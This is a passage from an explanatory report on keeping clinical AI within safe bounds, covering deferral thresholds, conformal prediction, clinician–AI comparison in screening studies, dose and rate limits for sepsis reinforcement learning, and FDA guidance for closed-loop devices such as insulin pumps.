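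Even for a proper chest film, a score of 0.97 for "normal" may not mean that 97% of films with that score are normal. A model is calibrated if its scores match the observed frequencies, so that 1 in 100 films scored 0.99 for "normal" turns out to be abnormal. If 3 in 100 do, the model is overconfident. Developers can correct this by counting outcomes on past films and adjusting the scores, but the correction is only valid for similar patients. Suppose a score of 0.99 for "normal" is accurate in a clinic where 3% of films are abnormal. In an emergency department where 10% are abnormal, a film with the same score would have about a 3.5% chance of being abnormal instead of 1%, even if the films looked no different from those in the clinic.

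A hospital can partly avoid the problem by not taking the scores at face value. It can rank past films by score, count the misses above several possible thresholds and choose a threshold based on those counts. This only requires the scores to rank safer films ahead of riskier ones.

### Coverage, selective risk and Chow's rule

Two quantities describe what a threshold does. Write f(x) for the model's answer on film x and y for the correct answer, and let g(x) equal 1 if the system answers and 0 if it defers. Then:

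coverage = P(g(x) = 1)

selective risk = P(f(x) ≠ y | g(x) = 1)

Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers itself, and selective risk is the error rate among those answered cases. The X-ray reader "answers" when it clears a film, so its selective risk is the number of misses per cleared film. The hospital's failure bound limits this rate to 1 per 1,000.

Suppose the hospital runs the AI on 10,000 films from a past month, which radiologists have since checked carefully, and tries two thresholds:

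| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Films cleared | 4,000 | 2,500 |
| Coverage | 40% | 25% |
| Clinically important misses | 12 | 2 |
| Selective risk | 3 per 1,000 | 0.8 per 1,000 |
| Films left for radiologists | 6,000 | 7,500 |

Only the stricter threshold meets the bound, although two misses are a small number to base a decision on (see "Testing whether the controls work"). It gives radiologists 1,500 more films to read each month, or about 50 a day. If each film takes two minutes, that is 50 hours of work a month. They could then catch ten findings that the looser threshold would have missed, one for every 150 extra films.

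The 1,500 films between the thresholds contain ten misses, or 6.7 per 1,000. That is more than twice the looser threshold's average of 3 per 1,000, because the 2,500 easiest films lower that average. Anyone who lowers a threshold should therefore check the miss rate among the films it adds.

Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, found it unclear how to set the threshold for an AI that rules out disease. They compared two candidate thresholds on 114,229 mammograms. One of their measures was the percentage of the caseload that the AI would remove.

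An older answer is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow derived for machines that read printed characters. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and declining to answer carries a penalty of d, the machine should answer only when the probability that its best answer is correct is at least 1 − d. With d = 0.1, that threshold is 90%. The rule changes slightly for the X-ray reader because its two kinds of error carry different penalties. If missing an important finding carries a penalty of C and having a radiologist read the film carries a penalty of r, the system should clear a film only when the probability of an important finding is below r/C. This assumes that the radiologist will find whatever is there.

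In the example, the films between the two thresholds have an average risk of 1 in 150, and those above the stricter threshold have an average risk of 1 in 1,250. The stricter threshold is therefore better than the looser one if the hospital considers a miss worse than 150 extra readings, and better than clearing nothing if it considers a miss less bad than 1,250 extra readings. Any threshold a hospital chooses implies a range for how many extra readings it would accept to avoid one miss, though few hospitals would be comfortable stating that number.

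Chow's rule needs true probabilities, which raw confidence scores often are not. It also minimises a weighted sum of misses and readings, which does not guarantee that the system stays within a bound. If one miss counted as much as 100 readings, the rule would select the looser threshold, which lets through three times as many findings as the hospital's bound allows.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a stated error rate without assuming that they are true probabilities. The model may return a set of labels instead of one, and the method guarantees how often that set will contain the correct label. In the most common version, split conformal prediction, the hospital keeps some labelled cases separate from training and uses them to find a cut-off. With 499 such cases and a target of at most 5% errors, it works as follows:

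1. The hospital collects 499 films with confirmed labels that played no part in training the model.
2. It gives each film a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct label. If a film is abnormal and the model gave "abnormal" a probability of 0.30, the score is 0.70. A high score means the model did badly.
3. It sorts the scores from smallest to largest. With n films and an error target of α, the cut-off is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here 500 × 0.95 = 475, so the 475th smallest score becomes the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.80.
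4. For a new film, the software tries each label and keeps those with a score of 0.80 or less, which are the labels with a probability of at least 0.20.
5. If only "normal" remains, the system clears the film. Otherwise a radiologist reads it.

For a film with 0.95 for "normal" and 0.05 for "abnormal", the label set contains only "normal", and the AI clears the film. For a film with 0.70 and 0.30, the set contains both labels, and the film goes to a radiologist. With a lower cut-off, such as 0.30, the set for a film with 0.60 and 0.40 would be empty. Olsson and colleagues interpret an empty set as typically a sign that the case is very different from the training data.

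The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new film comes from the same source as the other 499, its score for the correct label is equally likely to have any of the 500 ranks. The correct label stays in the set if that score is in the first 475, which has a probability of 475/500, or 95%. In symbols, P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α, where C(x) is the set of labels. The guarantee still holds if the model is poor, but more films keep both labels and go to a clinician.

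The 95% is an average over films, so, like the average miss rate in the previous section, it can hide a group of patients whose results are wrong far more often. A doctor therefore cannot tell a particular patient that her result has a 95% chance of being right.

X-ray software that calls every film normal, as in the earlier example, misses all 300 abnormal films in 10,000 but still meets the 5% error target, because the target is an average over all films. The usual remedy is to calibrate each label separately, using only abnormal films to set the cut-off for "abnormal". On average, at most 5% of abnormal films, or 15 of the 300, would then lose that label. If the AI cleared 2,500 films and all 15 were among them, its miss rate would be 6 per 1,000, six times the bound of 1 per 1,000. To stay within the bound while clearing that many films, the hospital would need an error target of about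 0.8% for abnormal films.

The argument about ranks also fails when patients, scanners or laboratories change, because a new film's score is then no longer equally likely to have any rank. Olsson and colleagues saw this when they switched scanners. A hospital can restore the guarantee by recalibrating on recent local films, if enough of them have confirmed labels.

### What happened with prostate biopsies

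Olsson and colleagues also tested conformal prediction under better conditions in the same 2022 study. They trained the AI on 6,951 biopsies from a Swedish screening trial and used another 837 from that trial for calibration, with separate cut-offs for benign tissue and cancer. The main test used 794 further biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners.

Alone, the AI made 14 errors, including 10 missed cancers. With conformal prediction at a 99.9% confidence level, it made one error, a missed cancer, and flagged 175 biopsies for a pathologist. Its coverage was 78% and its selective risk was 1 in 619. The result is less impressive by the measure used for the X-ray bound, because one of the 316 biopsies the system called benign contained cancer, a rate of about 3 per 1,000. However, the true rate can't be estimated well from a single error.

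Olsson and colleagues also had too few calibration cases to guarantee the 0.1% error rate that 99.9% confidence implies. Under the ranking rule above, a hospital needs at least 999 calibration cases with a given label to guarantee that rate for the label, and they had 471 benign biopsies and 366 with cancer. Grading the cancers was much harder than finding them. At 80% confidence, only 37% of the cancers received a single correct grade, and 43% received several possible grades.

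They then tested 179 biopsies with rare tissue patterns, many of them harmless growths that resemble cancer. The AI alone was wrong on 44 (25%). With conformal prediction, it flagged 143 biopsies (80%) and answered the other 36, getting 3 wrong. The method therefore caught most of the errors, but the selective risk was still 8% at a nominal confidence of 99.9%. None of the 179 biopsies produced an empty set, which should indicate unfamiliar tissue.

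### Comparing the AI with the clinician

The methods so far treat handing a case to a clinician as safe, but clinicians make mistakes too. Deferral improves a decision only if the clinician is more likely than the AI to get it right. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; final journal version 2023) describes CoDoC, a system built around this comparison.

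CoDoC needs three facts about each past case: the AI's confidence score, the clinician's decision and the confirmed diagnosis. From these it estimates whether the AI or the clinician does better at each level of confidence. It smooths the estimates because cancers are few, which makes the raw counts vary by chance. In use, it defers to the clinician at the confidence levels where clinicians do better and otherwise accepts the AI's answer. A setting determines how much weight it gives to sensitivity compared with specificity, the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears. Since CoDoC needs only the score from the AI, a hospital can add it to a commercial product that it cannot inspect or alter.

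Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on past mammograms from 25,856 British women. In Britain, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. When CoDoC deferred to this arrangement, specificity rose from 96.1% to 96.9% with no loss of sensitivity, and the number of human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. The test was a simulation using radiologists' past decisions, so it could not show how they would behave once the AI had taken most of their cases.

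For chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, CoDoC improved three of five commercial AI systems but not the two strongest, which were already much better than the radiologists. To find out whether a better method would have helped, Dvijotham and colleagues trained CoDoC on the test cases themselves, which would normally invalidate the evaluation, and it still gained almost nothing. The confidence scores did not identify films on which a radiologist would have corrected the AI. A hospital should therefore check with its own past cases that deferral corrects errors before it pays radiologists to read the deferred films.

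*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (2025) applied the idea to liver scarring. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, while the model was better at diagnosing early scarring. A system that chose between them reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 73.7% to 92.0%.

### Deferral in breast screening

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports PRAIM, a German study that tested deferral in routine breast screening. The study covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. Using two thresholds, the AI tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal and 1.5% as highly suspicious, and left the remaining 42% untagged. Radiologists still read every examination. If a radiologist called a highly suspicious examination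 normal, the software showed an alert and prompted a second look.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists with the AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for more tests. The alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Among the 262,055 examinations that the AI tagged as normal, radiologists found 45 cancers, or 0.17 per 1,000. The true number is probably higher, because a cancer that both the AI and the radiologists missed would only appear later. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the normal-tagged examinations, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and the recall rate 15% lower.

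PRAIM did not assign women to the two groups at random. Radiologists could see the "normal" tag before they chose which software to use, and some read the normal-tagged examinations with the AI and then switched to their old software for the rest. This left more cancers in the group without AI. Eisemann and colleagues corrected their analysis for this, and the result held under several alternative methods, but a result adjusted this much is weaker evidence than one from a randomized trial.

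The Swedish MASAI trial assigned women at random and used an AI risk score to determine how many radiologists would read each mammogram. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. Reading workload fell by 44%, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports.

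The final results cover interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds and include those that screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard double reading, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of the interval is just below the researchers' preset limit of 1.20, so the trial shows that AI support was not worse by more than that margin, but not that it prevented interval cancers. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the higher sensitivity mentioned earlier did not bring more false alarms.

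However, a risk score cannot flag every dangerous case. In the comparison of software versions, only about 45% of interval cancers received a score of 10, so MASAI's rule would have sent more than half of them to a single reader. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers detected by screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers.

In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram. In a Spanish study of 31,301 women, the AI instead classified low-risk mammograms as normal without any human reading, which is close to what the X-ray reader does. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% and that detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. The recall rate also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%, or about seven more recalls for each additional cancer detected.

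How a programme uses the AI also affects how much work it saves. Roy, Sossavi and Molière review different arrangements in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*. They conclude that triage consistently halves the workload without reducing detection, but that using the AI in place of the second radiologist may only move the work to the people who settle disagreements. They want programmes to report sensitivity, recalls and the net number of human readings together.

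### Whether language models decline when they should

A language model can decline to answer a question by saying, for example, "I don't know". *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 models decline medical questions when they should. It replaced the correct answer in multiple-choice questions with "None of the above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance". A model should choose this replacement every time, because the other options are all wrong.

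Guo and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, the leading model at the time, on difficult real cases from a medical journal. Each question offered three wrong diagnoses and a fourth option that let the model reject them or defer. The model chose the fourth option about half the time when it read "None of the above", 25% of the time when it read "I don't know", and 20% of the time when it read "I need assistance". Random guessing would choose it 25% of the time. Larger models in the same family were better at finding the right answer when it was present, but improved less at rejecting wrong ones.

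Part of the drop in the wording result may be reasonable, because "None of the above" is a more accurate answer than "I don't know" when a model has identified the right diagnosis and it is not listed. This does not explain why GPT-5.2 chose a wrong diagnosis in about half the cases even when "None of the above" was available.

*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) removed a key detail from questions without changing the existing answers, and compared versions with and without an option to abstain. It used conformal prediction to measure uncertainty by the number of answers left in the prediction set. For most models, removing the detail affected uncertainty much less than adding the option to abstain, although a doctor who loses a crucial test result should become much less certain. Larger models and more elaborate prompts brought little improvement. A hospital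 that wants a model to decline cases should therefore at least give it an explicit option to abstain, then test whether it abstains on the right ones.

Conformal prediction may not be available as a substitute, because it needs the probability of each answer. Machcha and colleagues had to leave OpenAI's reasoning models out of part of their study because the company does not disclose those probabilities.

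A model that agrees with doctors may still fail to abstain when it should. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), doctors and language models graded written answers to medical questions and could abstain. The doctors abstained more often as the questions became harder. The two models whose grades came closest to the doctors' never abstained, so none of their mistakes were flagged for a doctor to review. Abstaining at random would not help either, because the model would be as likely to refer a correct grade as a wrong one. Abstention is useful when selective risk (the error rate on the cases the model keeps) falls as coverage (the share of cases it keeps) falls.

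### Harder cases and less practice

Radiologists left with only the difficult films may miss more abnormalities, as noted earlier. They may also lose their sense of what a normal film looks like, and trainees may never acquire it.

In PRAIM, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations that the AI had tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. In the group with AI support, the normal-tagged examinations made up 59% of the total but only about 46% of the reading time. If the AI handled all of them, the radiologists' average time per remaining examination would rise from about 50 seconds to 67, an increase of a third. The tag itself may have encouraged faster reading, in which case the two groups differ less in difficulty than the reading times suggest. But keeping the old quota of examinations per hour would probably overload the radiologists.

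How much practice radiologists lose depends on coverage. With the stricter threshold, the example hospital's radiologists still read 7,500 films a month. About 7,200 of these show nothing important, and the share with important findings rises only from 3% to 4%. In a programme like PRAIM, removing the examinations the AI tagged as normal would raise the number of cancers from about 6 to 14 per 1,000 examinations read. Nearly 99% of the remaining examinations would still show no cancer, although many would look less obviously normal than those removed.

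Some deferred cases will also be hard for the clinician who receives them. The rare prostate tissue that conformal prediction flagged is typically difficult for pathologists too, so flagging it helps most if a specialist then reviews it. If every uncertain case goes to whoever is on duty, that clinician could also get it wrong.

The objection justifies limiting coverage and planning for lost practice, but it only weakly supports making radiologists read every easy film while urgent ones wait. The hospital could extend the earlier suggestion to keep some normal films on the worklist by returning a random 5% of the cleared films to it, unmarked. If the AI clears 2,500 films a month, that is 125 films, or about four hours of reading. This would preserve some practice and give the hospital a small, regular sample to check for the AI's misses.

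## Limiting what the system may recommend or do

A system can give a dangerous answer even when the case passes every input check and gets a high confidence score. The next set of controls therefore acts on the output. Each compares a recommendation or dose with a stated limit, so it works even if nobody can explain how the model reached its answer.

### Kinds of limit

| Control | What it catches | What it misses | Who should maintain it |
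|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility check | An output that contradicts the record, such as a "normal" result for a patient whose lung tumour a radiologist reported last month | A wrong output that fits the record | The hospital, which knows what its records contain |
| Dose limit | A tenfold overdose | A wrong dose within the usual range | Pharmacists |
| Rate limit | A sudden jump between two permitted doses | A slow drift towards a wrong dose | Pharmacists and the doctors who use the drug |
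| Forbidden combination | A drug that is dangerous with another drug or with a known illness | A combination nobody listed, or an illness nobody recorded | Pharmacists and specialists |
| Second model trained on other data | Errors that come from gaps in the first model's data | Errors that both models make | The supplier, with a new local test after each update |
| Training against unwanted outcomes | Some of the outcomes that developers defined | The rest of those, and all outcomes they did not define | The manufacturer, by retraining |

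Most of these controls depend on the patient's record. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives the example of insensible fluid loss, the water lost through the skin and breath, which no device records. Without this information, an AI may advise more fluid for a patient who visibly has too much already. A limit based on the recorded fluid balance would use the same incomplete figure and might fail to block the advice.

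A second model relies less on rules that someone thought of in advance, but its value depends on how often the two models fail on the same cases. At the looser threshold in the previous section, the X-ray reader cleared 4,000 films and missed 12 important findings. Suppose the system clears a film only if a second model also calls it normal, and the second model wrongly flags 10% of normal films. The system then clears about 3,600 films. If the second model misses 20% of findings and its errors are unrelated to the first model's, two or three of the 12 misses remain, or about 0.7 per 1,000 cleared films, which is within the hospital's bound of 1 per 1,000. But both models may miss the same faint tumours. If the second model misses 8 of the 12 findings, the rate is 2.2 per 1,000, which exceeds the bound. The hospital therefore needs to test the second model on the films that the first one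 gets wrong, because the second model's overall accuracy doesn't show how often the two fail together.

### The AI Clinician

Researchers have studied dose limits most closely in sepsis, a condition in which the body damages its own organs while responding to an infection. Doctors treat it with fluids through a drip and, if blood pressure stays too low, with vasopressors, drugs that raise it. Nobody has established the best balance between the two.

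In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) used reinforcement learning to look for a better treatment strategy. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy (a rule that assigns an action to each situation) that collects as much reward as possible. The AI Clinician learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions in the United States, not by experimenting on patients. It received a reward for each patient who survived 90 days and a penalty for each who died.

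The software divided each record into four-hour blocks and assigned the patient in each block to one of 750 states, as *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes. For each state, it chose one of 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. Komorowski and colleagues tested this policy on a separate database of 79,073 admissions. They estimated its value at 84.5 on a scale from −100 to +100, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' actual treatment. The policy recommended less fluid than the doctors gave and would have had patients on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%.

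Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had happened to give the doses that the AI Clinician recommended. The doses may not explain this difference, because doctors and the software may agree most often about patients who are easy to treat and would survive more often anyway. The study also did not test whether the policy ever recommended something that a doctor would consider obviously dangerous.

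### Sudden changes of dose

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) looked for one such danger, sudden changes in vasopressor dose, in a model similar to the AI Clinician. Their model learned from the same database but used a neural network in place of the 750 states. It could choose one of five doses of noradrenaline or an equivalent: 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 or 0.786 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. Clinicians change the dose gradually because noradrenaline wears off within minutes, so a sudden drop can cause a collapse in blood pressure, while a sudden rise can cause dangerously high pressure or an abnormal heart rhythm.

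The model chose each dose from the patient's current state without considering the previous dose, so nothing discouraged large changes between doses. Among 2,160 test patients, its policy made the largest possible jump, between 0 and 0.786 in either direction, at least once in 756 (35%). Doctors had made such a jump in 57 (2.6%). A limit on individual doses would not have prevented these jumps, since doctors use both 0 and 0.786.

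Jia and colleagues gave the model the change from the previous dose as an extra input and added a training penalty for any change above 0.75. The number of patients with a change that large fell to 170 (7.9%). However, a drop from 0.786 to 0.04 cuts the dose by 95% but is a change of only 0.746, so it is neither penalized nor counted.

The improvement came with a lower expected reward. The doctors' treatment scored 7.16, the original policy 10.9 and the modified policy 8.07, so the modification lost about three-quarters of the estimated gain over the doctors. Some of that gain may never have been real, because it was estimated using a statistical model of how patients respond rather than by treating patients.

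A penalty in training makes jumps rarer, while a rate limit on the output can rule them out. Suppose a patient is on 0.786 and the model recommends 0. The hospital allows software to lower the dose by at most 0.1 every 15 minutes. If r is the recommended dose and d is the current one, the rule for a reduction is:

new dose = max(r, d − 0.1)

The pump therefore goes to 0.686 instead of 0, and fifteen minutes later to 0.586. By then the patient's blood pressure has begun to fall, and the nurse stops the reduction while the patient is still receiving three-quarters of the original dose. Without the limit, the drug would have been almost gone before she noticed anything.

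If she had not been there, the dose would have reached zero at the eighth step, an hour and three-quarters after the first. A rate limit only slows a persistent error. The software should therefore alert a doctor as soon as the limit takes effect, show the recommendation it held back, and stop reducing the dose if blood pressure falls below a set level. Dose increases need a separate limit, because a patient whose pressure is collapsing may need more of the drug immediately.

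Which errors a limit catches also depends on where in the chain of treatment it is placed. *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) lists 19 possible causes of a sudden change in dose, identified by a team of safety engineers, machine-learning engineers and an intensive-care consultant. Five concerned the model's design or training, and others concerned wrong patient data. A limit on the model's recommendations addresses both groups. A limit inside the pump would also catch a nurse changing the rate too abruptly. Neither limit would catch a kinked line or a syringe containing only saline, so the analysis also counts pump alarms and nurses' checks among the safeguards.

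The same study required the model's rate of sudden changes to be "close to clinician practice" and concluded that the modified policy met this requirement. The policy made sudden changes in 8% of patients, compared with 3% for clinicians. The requirement had no numerical threshold, so whether these rates are close is debatable.

### Four hazardous scenarios

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) returned to the AI Clinician. With expert clinicians, they defined four situations in which a patient would probably receive far too much or too little of either treatment, then counted how often doctors had made each decision in 984,269 data points. Mean arterial pressure is the average pressure in the arteries, and central venous pressure, measured near the heart, is a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation.

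| Hazardous decision | Patient's condition | Times the condition arose | Times doctors made the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no vasopressor and little or no fluid | Mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B: maximum vasopressor dose | Mean arterial pressure above 95 mmHg | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C: no fluid | Arterial pressure of 55 or less and central venous pressure of 5 or less | 661 | 356 (54%) |
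| D: maximum fluid dose | Arterial pressure of 75 or more, central venous pressure of 15 or more, and over 10 litres of fluid already retained | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

In scenarios A, B and D, the original AI Clinician made fewer of these decisions than the doctors did. In scenario C, the difference was not statistically significant. The result held across a range of blood-pressure thresholds, which matters because doctors do not agree on exactly where low or high pressure begins.

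Festor and colleagues then retrained the model with a 30-point penalty, chosen by trial and error, for each hazardous decision. Across all four scenarios, doctors had made 21,489 hazardous decisions (2.2% of data points). The original AI Clinician recommended 20,079 and the retrained one 18,929 (1.9%), which is 12% fewer than the doctors but only 6% fewer than the original. The retrained model recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, possibly because it recommended treatment for low blood pressure in cases where the original had not.

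The estimated value of the policy fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the doctors. Festor and colleagues conclude that the constraints improved safety without substantially harming performance. Their figures can't quite establish this, because the retrained model's score includes the new penalties and the original's does not. The penalties made some fall inevitable, so the two scores don't show whether the treatment itself became better or worse. The researchers also did not assess whether patients fared better after decisions labelled safe.

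The 18,929 hazardous recommendations that remained are the more important result for control. One likely reason is that the model groups patients into coarse states. If a patient with a pressure of 54 falls into the same state as one with a pressure of 60, both get the same recommendation, although only one of them meets the definition of scenario A. A simple check on the output would avoid this problem, because each scenario is defined by measured values and a dose. Software could compare every recommendation with the four definitions and withhold any that match.

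A filter can block an unsafe recommendation, but it can't supply a better one. In scenario B, the software can refuse the maximum dose and leave the doctor to choose a lower one. In scenario A, the hazard is the absence of treatment, so after the filter rejects "do nothing", someone still has to decide what to do. Training can teach the model to offer an alternative, so it makes sense to use both, with the filter blocking unsafe recommendations that the model still makes after training. Neither deals with hazards outside the list. Festor and colleagues name several that a finished system would need to add, including rapid fluid infusions for patients with heart failure.

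### Training with a limit on harm

A fixed penalty is awkward to set. If it is too small the model ignores it, and if it is too large the model may avoid useful treatment. Newer work treats safety as a constraint. Developers give each step of treatment a reward r for progress and a separate cost c for danger, then look for the policy that does the following:

maximise E[Σ r], subject to E[Σ c] ≤ b

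Here E means the average over patients, Σ adds up the steps of treatment, and b is the most danger the developers will accept. A common way to solve this is to multiply the cost by a weight and subtract the result from the reward. The training program raises the weight while the average cost is above b and lowers it when the cost is below, so developers choose b but don't have to choose the weight.

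*A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows what such a cost can look like. For one group of patients outside its sepsis setting, it adds up four terms: high blood pressure from too much vasopressor, high lactate (a sign that tissues lack blood flow), low urine output and low oxygen in the blood. The pressure term is:

min(2, max(0, (mean arterial pressure − 85) / 10))

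The pressure term is 0 up to 85 mmHg, 1 at 95 and 2 from 105 upwards. The lactate term is 0 below 2 millimoles per litre and reaches 1 at 4. A patient with a pressure of 95, a lactate of 4 and normal urine and oxygen would have a cost of 2 at that step. Unlike a yes-or-no scenario, this cost lets the model treat a pressure of 104 as worse than one of 96.

*Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) found that constraining lactate led to fewer unsafe courses of treatment and more reward than leaving policies unconstrained. According to the paper, an unconstrained policy can exploit treatments that bring a quick improvement but leave the patient unstable. In Jia and colleagues' 2020 study, by contrast, improving safety eliminated most of the estimated benefit, so the size of the trade-off seems to depend on the constraint and on how developers define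 reward. The 2026 researchers ran each policy 100 times under each of five random seeds, which implies that the patients were simulated.

A constraint on average cost also permits a few very dangerous treatments if the rest are safe enough, just as an average miss rate can hide a high miss rate in one group. Each dose therefore still needs its own limit. The evidence for AI-guided fluid treatment in sepsis is still mostly retrospective, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*. The review describes decision support as appropriate at this stage but calls for stronger evidence before any system treats patients unsupervised.

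### Devices that sense and dose automatically

Some devices already adjust treatment without waiting for a person to approve each change. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers insulin pumps, ventilators, anaesthesia machines and pumps that control blood pressure. This non-binding guidance for manufacturers gives few specific recommendations on machine learning, but its account of limits and faults applies to any control algorithm.

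The devices all work in the same kind of loop. A sensor measures something in the patient, such as glucose. An algorithm compares the reading with a target and calculates a dose, which an actuator, such as a pump, delivers. The patient's body responds, and the sensor takes a new reading. Meals, movement and other drugs disturb the loop from outside.

The FDA recommends several limits on what the actuator may deliver. One is a range for the dose. In an anaesthesia machine, for example, the algorithm should never let oxygen fall below 21%, the level in ordinary air. Others cover how fast the dose may change and how far the patient's reading may overshoot the target. A limit on the total dose over time should count any drug the device has delivered that has not yet taken effect. This limit is especially important for insulin, which acts over hours. An algorithm that reacts only to the current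 reading could keep adding insulin because the earlier doses have not yet lowered that reading.

A closed loop can also hide a patient's decline. Suppose a patient is bleeding internally, and a pump holds their blood pressure at 70 mmHg by raising the noradrenaline dose sixfold. Because the pressure stays normal, the monitor's low-pressure alarm never sounds. The FDA warns of this effect and recommends that devices show current and past doses, with alarms where necessary. It also recommends a warning when a device has delivered its maximum for longer than expected without reaching the target.

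### When an insulin pump loses its sensor

An invented case shows how these features work together. A woman with diabetes uses a pump that normally delivers 0.8 units of insulin an hour. The algorithm has raised the rate to 2.4 units an hour after a late dinner. Each unit lowers her glucose by about 2 millimoles per litre (mmol/L). At two in the morning, she rolls over and pulls the glucose sensor off her arm.

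The pump first has to detect the fault. A missing signal is easy to detect, and the pump might wait a few minutes in case it returns. A sensor that stays attached but sticks at 14 mmol/L is more dangerous, because the algorithm would keep giving insulin for a high reading that is no longer true. The pump could detect this from a reading that never varies, or from one that does not fall despite a large dose. If both checks fail, the limit on total insulin still restricts the harm.

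Once the pump detects the loss, it enters its fallback mode and stops adjusting the dose automatically. In the FDA's example of a disconnected sensor, the device continues treatment at a predetermined level and notifies the user. Here that level is 0.8 units an hour. If the pump instead continued at 2.4 until seven, it would deliver 12 units rather than 4, and the extra 8 could lower her glucose by 16 mmol/L, which is more than enough to kill her. For the noradrenaline pump discussed earlier, the safer choice was to continue at the last rate approved by a clinician, but the last rate here was the algorithm's temporary response to a meal.

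The alarm now has to wake her and show her what to do. The FDA asks manufacturers to consider how quickly users can react, whether they can reach the necessary controls and what training they need. The display should show why the mode changed, how much insulin the pump has delivered, the recent readings and how to fix the problem. If the alarm showed only "sensor error", she would have to work out whether the pump had stopped, continued or increased insulin.

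She silences the alarm and goes back to sleep. At six she pricks her finger, finds a glucose of 15 mmol/L and injects 4 units by hand. At seven she attaches a new sensor, which reads 13. By then one unit has acted, and the other three should bring her down to about 7. The pump has no record of the injection. If it resumed automatic control at once, it might deliver another 3 units in response to the reading of 13, which would take her to about 1, a level that can cause seizures and death.

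For this reason, the FDA recommends that a device prompt the user to report any treatment they gave in the meantime before it resumes automatic control. It also recommends entrance criteria, conditions that the device checks before starting automatic treatment. For this pump, they could be a working sensor, several consistent readings and an answer about any injections. Users will sometimes answer incorrectly, so the pump might reasonably start with a lower insulin limit for the first few hours.

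### Handing over to a simpler controller

Engineers can build a more capable fallback than a fixed rate by pairing the complex algorithm with a simple one that they can verify, meaning they can show that it meets its specification under all the conditions they have defined. A monitor checks each dose that the complex algorithm proposes. If the dose could lead to an unsafe state, the monitor rejects it and the simple algorithm takes over. The FDA's guidance allows for such supervisory layers, which determine how and when a device changes mode. This design is attractive for AI because nobody has to verify or explain the complex algorithm, provided the monitor and the simple algorithm can contain its errors.

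The monitor must act early enough for the simple controller to succeed. In the insulin pump, the simple controller might stop insulin and restart it at the normal rate when it is safe. But stopping the pump does not remove insulin already in the body. Let G be the current glucose, I the units still to act, u the proposed dose and s the amount by which each unit lowers glucose. If glucose must stay at 4 mmol/L or above, the monitor should accept the dose only if:

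G − s(I + u) ≥ 4

This ignores food, which would raise glucose. If the reading is 10, 2 units have yet to act and s is 2, one more unit would bring glucose down to exactly 4, so the monitor accepts it. Two more units would bring it to 2, so the monitor rejects that dose. If the monitor intervened only when the reading itself was near 4, the insulin that causes the harm would already be in the body.

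The calculation is only as accurate as s. If the woman has been exercising and each unit now lowers her glucose by 3 mmol/L, the single extra unit would take her from 10 to 1. The monitor should therefore use the highest plausible value of s. With s at 3, it would allow no extra insulin at a reading of 10. This protects her from low glucose but leaves her glucose high more often, which also does damage over the years.

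Verifying the simple controller's code is therefore only part of the evidence. The manufacturer also has to show that the controller can bring the patient back to safety from every condition in which it might take over, across the range of patients who will use the device. The monitor must be shown to switch in time despite sensor errors and delays, and the switch must not disturb treatment. The FDA recommends testing under foreseeable worst-case conditions, including sensor noise, lost signals and pump failures. Independence also matters, because if both controllers and the monitor use the same faulty glucose sensor, all three will be wrong.

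A simple rule also needs its own clinical evidence. The FDA describes a dosing table that was tested in a trial with hourly adjustments. A device that applies the same table every few minutes may have different effects, even if its software follows the table correctly.

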